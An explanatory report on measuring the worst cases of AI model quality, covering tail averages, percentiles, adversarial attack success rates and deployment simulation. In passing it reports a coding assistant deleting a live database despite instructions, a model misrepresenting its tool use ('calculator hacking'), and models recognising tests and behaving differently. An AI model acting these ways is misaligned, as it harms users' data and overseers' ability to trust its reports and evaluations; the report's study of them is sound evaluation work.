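# Tail metrics for AI model quality: low percentiles, worst cases and adversarial failure rates

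## What a test score measures and what the average leaves out

A tail metric measures how an AI model does on its worst cases. Examples are the average score over the worst five per cent of a test and the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. Most test reports lead instead with an average over everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe mean success rates as the dominant way to evaluate AI agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as answering questions. They point out that a reader cannot tell from a mean success rate whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random, or whether its failures are formatting slips or deleted files.

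### Cases, scores and graders

A test case is one input for a model and a way to grade the response. The input may be a single question or a long task, such as booking a flight. Testers may take inputs from ordinary use, alter them slightly, choose rare ones, or search for ones that make the model fail. A score is the grade for one response, which in this report ranges from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The grader is the person or program that assigns it.

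Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, language models and people. Code can run a program's tests or compare an answer with the expected text. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. A language model with a written marking scheme handles free text better, but its grades can change from one run to the next. Testers calibrate both against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

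A low score may reflect a bad response or a grading error. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking case because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, recommends that testers check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound advice for an average, but a representative sample contains few of the very worst responses, so the check gives only weak evidence of how well the grader scores them.

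Pass-or-fail grading also discards the severity of failures. A misplaced comma that breaks a file format and a wiped customer database can both score 0, and no later calculation can recover the difference from those scores. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Three models with the same mean

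Three hypothetical models answer patients' questions about their medicines. A tester asks each model the same 100 questions. A sound answer scores 0.75 or higher, depending on how serious its flaws are. An answer that is mostly wrong scores 0.20, and one that recommends a dangerous dose scores 0.

| Model | Scores on 100 cases | Mean | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 on 90, 0.75 on 10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
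| B | 0.92 on 90, 0.20 on 6, 0 on 4 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0 |
| C | about 0.911 on 90, 0.20 on 10 | 0.84 | about 0.911 | 0.20 |

The second column gives each model's score distribution, meaning which scores occur and how often. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. For model B, that is (90 × 0.92 + 6 × 0.20 + 4 × 0) / 100 = 0.84. The median is the middle score in order from lowest to highest or, with 100 scores, the point halfway between the 50th and the 51st. The tail is the low end of that order. Where it begins is a convention, and a tester may choose the worst ten per cent, the worst five per cent or the single worst case.

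The three models have the same mean score. B has the highest median, followed by C and then A, although B is the only one that ever recommends a dangerous dose. A patient would have good reason to prefer A, because its worst five answers average 0.75, compared with 0.20 for C and 0.04 for B.

A and B have the same mean because B's gains and losses cancel. Suppose the same ten questions give A and B their lowest scores. On the other ninety, B beats A by 0.07 each time, a total gain of 6.3 points. On the hard ten, B scores 0.55 lower than A on six and 0.75 lower on four, a total loss of 6.3 points. The mean is therefore the right summary for someone who would accept four dangerous doses and six mostly wrong answers in exchange for ninety slightly better ones. That trade is fair for uses where gains and losses add up and no single error does much harm, such as drafting product descriptions that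 an editor will read anyway, but not for advice on medicines.

The median can hide bad answers even more than the mean does. If all ten of B's bad answers fell to 0, its mean would drop slightly, from 0.84 to 0.828, but its median would stay at 0.92. As long as more than half of the scores are good, the median doesn't reflect how bad the rest are. This is presumably part of why Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, still prefers the mean if he can have only one number. Brooker's *Tail Latency Might Matter More Than You Think* adds that no single statistic gives the full picture and that an engineer probably wants several.

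On a scale from 0 to 1, one disaster among 100 cases can lower the mean by at most 0.01, so a few disasters are easy to miss. Some measures of model quality have no such limit. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) examines one of them, cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a language model gives less probability to the piece of text that actually came next. A few very large penalties can dominate the mean, and the median then tracks the model's typical behaviour better. The paper describes a change in training that made the mean penalty worse while a language-model judge rated the resulting text higher. It recommends looking at several points of the distribution, with the median for the typical case and the 95th percentile to track the large penalties.

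### Which input arrives, and which output the model samples

Model B's scores vary from question to question for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a language model normally draws each word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get a good answer on one run and a dangerous one on another. A single run through the test can't separate these two effects.

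Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity to split it:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first term measures how much the model's average score varies from question to question, and the second measures how much its repeated answers to the same question differ.

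Two hypothetical agents show why it matters whether variance lies between tasks or within them. Both face 100 pass-or-fail tasks. The first always passes the same 84 and fails the other 16. The second passes each task with probability 0.84. Both have a long-run mean of 0.84 and a total variance of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.134. All of that variance lies between tasks for the first agent and within tasks for the second. If a user's task is among the 16, the first agent will fail it on every attempt, but a tester can find those 16 and warn people about them. A user of the second agent can try again, provided that she notices the failure and it did no lasting damage. One run through the test gives roughly the same result for both, so telling them apart requires repeated runs on the same tasks.

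Real tests show milder versions of the same contrast. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports on two sets of problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. A group of language models averaged about 83 per cent on each. The table questions varied more in difficulty than the logic problems, and the models answered each one more consistently from run to run. Wang compared pairs of models across many tests and found that the randomness of the answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. Much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out when two models are compared on the same questions, so this result does not show that this randomness accounts for most of the spread in one model's scores.

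This distinction matters in safety testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that most safety tests vary the inputs but take only one or a few answers to each. They gave five models with safety training 313 harmful requests, none of them disguised to trick the model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when they always chose the most probable next word. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to every request and counted the requests with at least one harmful answer. The share rose to 74.0 per cent for the Llama model and 63.9 per cent for the Qwen model. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the grader was automated, and a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would add about one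 false hit per request.

A tail can be taken over inputs (the questions on which the model does worst), outputs (the worst answers it gives to one question) or groups of cases. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 tests of language models. The tests varied a good deal in how evenly performance was spread across their subject areas, so a good overall score could come from a few strong areas.

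It can also be taken over users. Suppose ten patients each sent ten of the 100 questions to model B. If every patient received one of the ten bad answers, each patient's average score would be 0.83 or 0.85. If all ten bad answers went to the same patient, perhaps because she writes in a language the model handles poorly, her average would be 0.12 and everyone else's 0.92. The 100 scores are the same in both cases, so the tester can distinguish the cases only by recording which patient sent each question.

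### Why volume matters

A failure that almost no user will ever see can still happen daily at the company that runs the model. Suppose a model fails badly once in a million requests and receives a million requests a day. It will fail badly once a day on average, though some days will pass without a failure. The chance that all million requests in a day go well is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure that day is about 63 per cent. Over a week, it exceeds 99.9 per cent.

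Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote, but they treat the expected count of one as the probability of at least one failure. That approximation works only when the expected count is far below one. The 63 per cent figure assumes that failures occur independently. They may instead cluster, for example when a news story leads thousands of people to ask the same awkward question on the same afternoon. The average can then still be one a day while most days have no failures and a few have many.

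*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day on the consumer versions of OpenAI's chatbot in June 2025. OpenAI has grown since then, and by July 2026 it reported more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). At one failure per million messages, the June 2025 volume would produce about 2,600 failures a day, but a test of 100 randomly chosen cases would have about one chance in 10,000 of containing even one.

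Engineers who run large computer systems met this arithmetic earlier, in response times. Brooker imagines a service that usually answers in about 10 milliseconds but takes about 100 milliseconds one time in a hundred. A web page that calls many such services at once has to wait for the slowest. With ten calls, roughly one page in ten is slow. With a hundred calls, 63 per cent of pages are slow, the same figure as before, because the expected number of slow calls is again one. Brooker therefore advises engineers to watch the high percentiles of response time and warns against averages that leave out the slowest calls.

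Bank rules similarly relied for years on value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed at a chosen level of confidence. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced it with expected shortfall to capture what it called "tail risk". Expected shortfall is the average of all losses beyond the value-at-risk level (Basel Committee, 2019), so it also reflects how large those losses are.

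Aviation sets explicit targets for its rarest failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and they drew on such fields to design their measures of AI agents' reliability. Their overall reliability score is an average, and they exclude safety violations from it because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent could still average well.

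## Ordinary, perturbed, adversarial and edge-case inputs

A rate of one failure per million requests means little until someone says which requests. For an AI model, the answer is an input distribution: the population of inputs that might arrive, with the probability of each. If P(x) is the probability of input x, and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on it, then

failure probability = the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs x

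The model determines f, and its users or testers determine P. The failure probability can therefore change even if nobody touches the model.

In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right on 55.3 per cent of images from the Americas and 32.8 per cent of images from Africa. Its overall accuracy would be about 53 per cent with nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, and about 35 per cent with the proportions reversed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the probability of a severe behaviour depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts. The paper builds an artificial distribution for comparing models and warns readers not to treat its probabilities as estimates of what happens in real use.

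The meaning of a failure rate depends on whether testers sample inputs from actual use, alter them at random, select them because they are rare, or search for ones that make the model fail.

### Sampling from ordinary use

In-distribution test inputs are representative of the model's intended use. The tester draws them uniformly at random from a log of real requests. The model's failure rate on this sample estimates the prevalence of failure, which is the share of all requests in that use on which the model fails.

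An unreleased model has no such log. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the previous model's log instead. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and automated graders count the known kinds. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the forecast was.

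OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method, deployment simulation, to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of a tool. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

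An error like this could mean that users had started asking different things, or that the simulation failed to reproduce the model's real working conditions. To tell which, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained. If the simulation had reproduced the working conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the borrowed inputs represented the new ones fairly well.

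The method has a modest advantage over the much simpler forecast that nothing will change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, that forecast worked about as well overall, but simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the ones developers most need to know about before a release.

The sample also leaves out ChatGPT users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business customers, developers who use the API, and every conversation with an attached file. A sample of any size drawn this way would miss a failure that occurs only when a patient uploads a scan of her prescription.

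Rare failures are harder to detect and measure. The researchers checked GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour after its release using a sample of about 700,000 real replies, and assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, the audit could detect a kind of misbehaviour that occurred in as few as one reply in 35,000, or about 0.003 per cent. At that rate, it would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. OpenAI says its experiments can measure how often a behaviour occurs down to a rate of one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a failure at that rate would still have occurred about 13,000 times a day. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million.

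Agents are hard to replay because they change files and databases as they work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another language model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063 per cent), such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 (0.135 per cent) for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models faced the same tasks, so the percentages are better for comparing the models than for forecasting how often either will misbehave. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

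Even a sample of the right tasks can mislead if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests, but nearly all the cases from conventional test sets. The agent simulation was less convincing, as GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a way to find the cause by summarising tasks from the institute's staff's real use of a coding assistant and running them in a test environment. If a model recognises a test more often there than in the original setting, the environment is the likely reason, because the tasks are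 the same.

Outside testers rarely have private logs. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Testers can also simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of a customer-service agent that handles card deliveries. The developers used half of 8,000 real conversations to set up simulated customers and kept the other half for comparison. That comparison is essential because a simulator generates its own inputs, and nothing else ties them to what real customers ask.

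### Altered inputs and rare inputs

Perturbed inputs are ordinary inputs that a tester has changed in ways that should not change the right answer, without regard to the model's weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues make three kinds of change in their tests of agents. They reword the request, rearrange the data (by reordering fields or changing the date format, for example), and make some tools time out or return errors. They leave deliberate attacks out. For each kind of change, they run the same tasks with and without it and compute

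robustness = min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent has a robustness ratio of 0.90, as does one whose accuracy falls from 50 to 45 per cent, so the ratio needs to be reported with the original accuracy. The ratio can also fail to show new failures when new successes offset them. If an agent fails ten of 100 tasks that it passed before rewording, and passes ten others that it had failed, its robustness ratio is still 1.

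The failure rate on perturbed inputs depends on how often the tester makes each change, which may not match how often it occurs in real use. Suppose that real tools time out once in 1,000 calls and the test makes them time out once in five. The test then shows how well the agent copes with timeouts, but the measured failure rate will probably be far higher than the rate users experience. The changes may also not resemble those that occur in real use. Koh and colleagues warn that a model can withstand artificial changes, such as noise added to a photograph, and still do badly on real differences between hospitals or cameras.

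Edge cases are valid inputs that are rare or extreme in ordinary use. For a model that answers questions about medicines, an edge case might be a question about a newborn who weighs two kilograms or a patient who takes fourteen drugs. The tester selects edge cases by a rule about the input, without first looking at the model's answers. Testing on them gives a conditional failure rate, which is the chance that the model fails given that the input is an edge case of this kind.

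A type of input's contribution to the overall failure rate is the model's failure rate on that type multiplied by the type's share of real use. If the type makes up 0.2 per cent of requests and the model fails on 30 per cent of those, it accounts for 60 failures per 100,000 requests. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only two such cases on average, so testers who care about them have to collect them separately.

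### Searching for failures

Adversarial inputs come from a search against the model, in which a person or program typically tries an input, looks at the response and changes the input until the model fails or the budget runs out. The attack success rate estimates how often this search, with this budget, makes this model fail. The search doesn't account for how likely an ordinary user is to send the input, which may be a string of symbols that no one else will ever type or a trick that thousands of people copy from a forum the next day. Eshra and colleagues write that such testing shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is.

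Looser searches have the same limitation. Researchers at Anthropic simulate deployments in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, then run models through them. A harmful action in a simulation shows that the model will act that way under some conditions, but not how often users create those conditions.

Williams and colleagues provide figures on how far a rate from selected cases can be from a prevalence. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. For GPT-5.1, failures on this set compare with failures in real use as follows:

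| Type of content | Failures on selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | about 420 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | about 1,280 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | about 125 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0 |

Multiplying the first column of figures by a single factor would not give the second. Ranking the categories by failures on the selected prompts would put violence well above sexual content, but in real use sexual content failures were almost five times as common as violence failures. Real conversations also produced extremism failures, although the selected extremism prompts produced none.

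The two rates can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on the selected prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Across three successive releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in the categories that both methods covered. Results on the selected prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, and deployment simulation correctly predicted 12. OpenAI still uses difficult prompts and deliberate attacks, because a random sample would contain few or none of the rarest dangerous requests.

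### The same text under different labels

A test case's group depends on how the tester obtained it, so the same text can belong to different groups in different tests. Suppose that a question about a dose allows 500 different single-letter typos and exactly one of them leads to a dangerous answer. If a patient made that typo and the tester took her message from a log, it is an ordinary, or in-distribution, input. If a program picks one of the 500 typos at random, it is a perturbed input, and the failure rate for that question is one in 500, or 0.2 per cent. If the tester tries all 500 and keeps the one that works, it is an adversarial input, and the search has succeeded. Someone worried about careless typing would look at the 0.2 per cent rate, while someone worried about an attacker would look at the result of the search.

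How to classify inputs in a rare dialect also depends on the population. If 0.3 per cent of a service's requests are in the dialect, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about three of them, and those three are ordinary inputs. If the tester deliberately collects 300 more, those are edge cases. All of them would be ordinary for a service in the region where most people speak the dialect. A program that converts standard requests into the dialect produces perturbed inputs, and only a speaker of the dialect can judge whether anyone would write that way.

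Random paraphrases of a question are perturbed inputs, but picking the lowest-scoring of ten is a search with a budget of ten. If each paraphrase has an independent 5 per cent chance of making the model fail, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A tester can report that as a worst-of-ten result, but it would be a mistake to save the worst paraphrase for each question and later present the collection as random rewordings, since its failure rate would be nearer 40 per cent than 5.

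An attack developed against one model is adversarial for that model, but on another model it tests only whether the weakness carries over. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had written to break earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused less often, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat them. The comparison therefore favours the newer model, and a high refusal rate on old attacks is weak evidence about what a new search would find. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, which is closer to a new search.

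### How a pooled score can rise while every part falls

A single score that combines all four kinds of input depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Suppose a team tests two versions of a medicines model on 1,000 pass-or-fail cases each. Adversarial cases take a lot of work to produce, and the team manages only 50 for the second test, so the mix changes between the tests.

| Inputs | Version 1 passes | Version 2 passes |
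|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 360 of 400 (90%) | 616 of 700 (88%) |
| Perturbed | 160 of 200 (80%) | 117 of 150 (78%) |
| Adversarial | 120 of 300 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Edge cases | 60 of 100 (60%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| All | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 803 of 1,000 (80.3%) |

Version 2 does worse on every kind of input, yet its pooled score is 10.3 points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Applying version 1's mix to version 2's pass rates separates the two effects:

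0.4 × 88 + 0.2 × 78 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 55 = 65.3 per cent

With the mix held constant, the score falls by 4.7 points. The easier mix adds 15 points, so the overall score rises.

Fixed weights would prevent the reversal, but they are hard to choose. A random sample from the log already contains edge cases, ordinary typos and rewordings at their natural frequency, so adding more of them to the pool counts them twice. The log is a poor basis for predicting how common attacks will be, because that depends on who wants to break the model and what they stand to gain. It is better to report the four results separately.

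### A reporting grid

A small table can show the mean and a tail statistic for each kind of input. The figures below are invented, again for a model that answers questions about medicines. The rows use different tail statistics because their inputs came from different procedures.

| Inputs | How the tester obtained them | Mean score | Tail statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 2,000 questions at random from June's log | 0.91 | Average of the worst five per cent: 0.38 |
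| Perturbed | 500 of those questions, each with ten random rewordings | 0.89 | Average of the lowest score in each ten: 0.71 |
| Adversarial | 200 harmful goals, with 50 adaptive attempts at each | 0.97 | Goals reached at least once: 31% |
| Edge cases | 100 questions each about newborns, kidney failure and patients on ten or more drugs | 0.80 | Accuracy on the worst of the three groups: 0.62 |

The model averaged 0.91 on a random sample of June's questions, and its worst 100 answers averaged 0.38. When the tester reworded 500 of those questions at random, the average was 0.89. If a patient had used the worst of ten wordings for each question, the average would have been 0.71.

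An adversarial attempt scores 0 if it extracts harmful help and 1 otherwise, so a flat refusal gets full marks. The adversarial row's mean, the highest in the grid, therefore doesn't show that the model handles attacks better than other inputs. Of the 10,000 attempts, 300 succeeded, and together they reached 62 of the 200 goals (31 per cent). That rate applies to an attacker using this method with 50 attempts per goal, and it would probably rise with more attempts.

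The tester graded the edge cases as pass or fail, and the model passed 240 of 300. It passed 91 of the questions about kidney failure and 87 of those about patients on many drugs, but only 62 of those about newborns. If one in 200 questions in June's log belongs to these three groups, split equally among them, the groups account for about one failure per 1,000 questions, and nearly two thirds of those failures are on questions about newborns.

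## The fifth percentile and the average of the worst five per cent

The fifth percentile and the tail average are common measures of the low end of a score distribution. The fifth percentile is the score below which the worst five per cent of cases fall, and the tail average is the mean score of those cases. The two measures can rank the same models differently.

### Definitions for scores and for losses

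Let X be the score of a randomly drawn test case, with low scores bad, and let α be the share of cases that the tester counts as the tail, such as 0.05. The α-quantile is

q_α = the smallest score x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

A percentile is a quantile with its level given in per cent. With 100 scores, the fifth percentile is the fifth-lowest score. Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores, which can give a slightly different figure.

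The tail average is the mean of all the quantiles from level 0 up to level α:

T_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q_u du

With 100 scores and α = 0.05, the average of the worst five per cent is the mean of the five lowest scores. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that this calculation approaches the true tail average as the tester draws more independent cases.

For the three medicines models, which all average 0.84, the results are:

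| Model | Fifth percentile | Mean of the five lowest | Mean of the ten lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B and C have the same fifth percentile, although B recommended a dangerous dose four times and C never did. B's four lowest scores could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.20 without changing its fifth percentile. But a fifth dangerous answer would drop that percentile from 0.20 to 0, while the tail average would only fall from 0.04 to 0.

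A second formula shows what the tail average adds to the percentile:

T_α = q_α − (1/α) × E[max(q_α − X, 0)]

The last term is the average shortfall below the percentile, counting cases above it as zero, divided by the fraction of cases in the tail. For B, four answers in 100 fall short by 0.20, so the average shortfall is 0.008 and the tail average is 0.20 − 0.008/0.05 = 0.04. No answer from C falls below its fifth percentile, so its percentile and tail average are equal.

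Finance works with losses, where high is bad. If L is the loss and a is a confidence level such as 0.95, then

VaR_a = the smallest loss z for which P(L ≤ z) ≥ a

CVaR_a = the mean loss over the worst 1 − a share of cases

If the loss is one minus the score, model B's fifth percentile of 0.20 corresponds to a 95 per cent VaR of 0.80, and its tail average of 0.04 corresponds to a 95 per cent CVaR of 0.96. The conversion can fail for the percentile, though not for the tail average, when exactly five per cent of cases are bad. With five scores of 0 and 95 of 1, the fifth-lowest score is 0, but the 95 per cent VaR is a loss of 0, which corresponds to a score of 1.

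VaR stands for value-at-risk. The tail average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), expected shortfall or tail value-at-risk (TVaR). Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR and expected shortfall, as they define them, are the same quantity, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) treats TVaR and CVaR as equivalent. All of these measure the size of the tail, not its shape. The shape is how quickly failures become rarer as they get worse, and it is much harder to estimate.

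Older papers need more careful reading because their terms for the tail average vary. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out that "mean shortfall" has sometimes meant the average of losses strictly beyond VaR, and "tail VaR" the average of losses at or beyond it. The two averages differ whenever several cases tie at the boundary, which is very common in tests of language models.

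### Ties and coarse rubrics

Six of model B's answers tie at 0.20, but only one of them belongs in the worst five. The correct average is 0.04, which counts the four answers below 0.20 and one of the tied answers. Averaging every answer at or below 0.20 gives 0.12, and averaging only those below it gives 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev describe counting only part of a tied group as splitting the "atom" of probability at the boundary.

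The mistake can reverse a comparison. Suppose a grader marks answers on a five-step rubric of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a test of 100 cases, a model's spring release gets two scores of 0, three of 0.25 and nothing else below 0.5. The autumn release gets four scores of 0 and twenty of 0.25. It is worse at the low end, and its tail average is 0.05, down from 0.15 in spring. But a tester who averages every answer at or below the fifth percentile will get 0.15 for spring and about 0.21 for autumn, an apparent improvement, because all twenty of autumn's 0.25 scores are included and raise the average.

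The fifth percentile is 0.25 for both releases. On a rubric this coarse, it can stay the same while answers get much worse, then drop a whole step when one more answer gets a 0. It can also jump when the tester changes the level. Model B's fifth percentile is 0.20, but its fourth is 0. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the tail average changes gradually with the level, so the conventional choice of five per cent affects it less.

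### Pass-or-fail results

With pass-or-fail grades, the fifth percentile of single results and the tail average can both be calculated from the failure rate, so neither adds information. The fifth percentile is 0 if at least five per cent of cases fail, and 1 otherwise. If the failure rate, f, is below five per cent, the tail average is 1 − f/0.05, so a failure rate of three per cent gives 0.40. At five per cent or above, the tail average is 0, so a model that fails six per cent of the time gets the same score as one that fails 40 per cent of the time.

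If a model's true failure rate is exactly five per cent, its measured fifth percentile will be 0 in about half of all large tests and 1 in the other half, and making the test larger will not change this. Acerbi and Tasche show that the measured quantile is unstable in this way whenever the true quantile is not unique, but that the tail average still converges.

The tester must average pass-or-fail results over something to get a useful tail, such as repeated runs of a task, one user's requests or the cases in one group. Of the two agents that pass 84 per cent of the time, the one that always fails the same 16 tasks has a fifth-percentile success rate per task of 0. The other fails at random, so its fifth percentile approaches 0.84 as the number of runs per task grows.

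When each task is run only a few times, chance can produce an apparent tail. If a tester runs the second agent ten times on each of a large number of tasks, the measured success rates will vary by chance. The fifth percentile will be 0.6 and the tail average about 0.57, even though all the tasks are equally hard for this agent. These figures are meaningful only when compared with what chance alone would produce, and percentiles need confidence intervals like any other estimate.

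What to average over depends on what the tester is worried about. Per-user averages show which users get consistently poor service, but they can hide isolated severe failures, because one dangerous answer out of 20 lowers a user's average by at most 0.05.

### Combining the parts of a system

Quantiles can also mislead when a system has several parts. Suppose an agent handles refunds in two steps, first looking up the order and then issuing the payment. Each step has a 4 per cent chance of an error that takes up an hour of staff time, and the errors are independent.

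Each step alone loses no time on 96 per cent of tasks, so the 95 per cent quantile of its loss is zero. If different teams build the two steps, both can report a quantile loss of zero. But the chance that both steps go well is 0.96², or 92.16 per cent. This is below 95 per cent, so the quantile loss of the whole agent is one hour.

The tail average avoids this problem. For each step, the worst five per cent of tasks consists of the 4 per cent that cost an hour and another 1 per cent that cost nothing, for an average of 0.8 hours. For the whole agent, 0.16 per cent of tasks cost two hours and 7.68 per cent cost one. The worst five per cent therefore averages

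(0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.032 hours

This is less than 1.6 hours, the sum of the two separate figures. A measure of risk is subadditive if the risk of a combined system never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. The tail average is subadditive, but the quantile is not.

Subadditivity is one of four properties that *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed for measures of financial risk. The paper calls a measure with all four "coherent". The other three can be stated in terms of losses. A system that never loses more than another should not have a higher risk, doubling every loss should double the risk, and adding a fixed amount to every loss should add that amount to the risk. Quantiles satisfy these three. Rockafellar and Uryasev stress that CVaR is coherent even when losses take only a few separate values, as rubric scores do. They also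 stress that the two simplified versions, which average either the losses beyond VaR or those at or beyond it, are not coherent.

One of those versions, the average of all losses at or beyond the quantile, fails for the refund agent. For each step, the quantile is 0, so the average includes every task and is 0.04 hours. For the whole agent, it is about 1.02 hours, far more than the sum of the steps' averages. Acerbi and Tasche construct a similar case from two risky bonds that never default together.

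Independence is a strong assumption, and the tail average is still informative without it:

| How the two steps fail | Tasks with an error | 95% quantile loss | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same task | 8% | 1 hour | 1.00 hour |
| Independently | 7.84% | 1 hour | 1.03 hours |
| Always on the same task | 4% | 0 | 1.60 hours |

When the errors always coincide, the agent's failures are at their most severe, at two hours each. The quantile loss is still 0, but the tail average reaches its maximum of 1.6 hours. Teams that test components separately can therefore add the components' tail averages to get an upper limit on the whole agent's tail average, however the failures overlap.

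That limit holds only if losses add up. If a wrong lookup and a wrong payment each waste an hour on their own, but together send money to a stranger, the combined loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses. Testing the steps separately would then give no upper limit, and someone would have to test the whole agent.

### Comparing models at every level

A ranking of models at the five per cent level might change at two or ten per cent. Economists compare whole distributions so that they don't have to choose a level. One model has first-order dominance over another if its quantile is at least as high at every level, and anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer it. Second-order dominance requires only that the tail average is at least as high at every level, from the worst cases up to all of them. A risk-averse person, for whom a given improvement matters more at the bottom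 of the scale than at the top, should then prefer that model.

None of models A, B and C has first-order dominance over another, because the models with the worst bad answers also have the best good ones. But A has second-order dominance over C, and C over B. For every tail size, A's tail average is at least as high as C's, and C's is at least as high as B's. All three averages are 0.84 when the tail is the entire test. A risk-averse patient should therefore prefer A to C and C to B, however risk-averse they are.

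Often neither model dominates the other. A fourth model that scored 0.80 on every question would have a higher tail average than A at the five per cent level (0.80 against 0.75) but a lower mean (0.80 against 0.84). No statistic can settle which is better, because that depends on how much quality the user would give up in ordinary answers to improve the worst ones.

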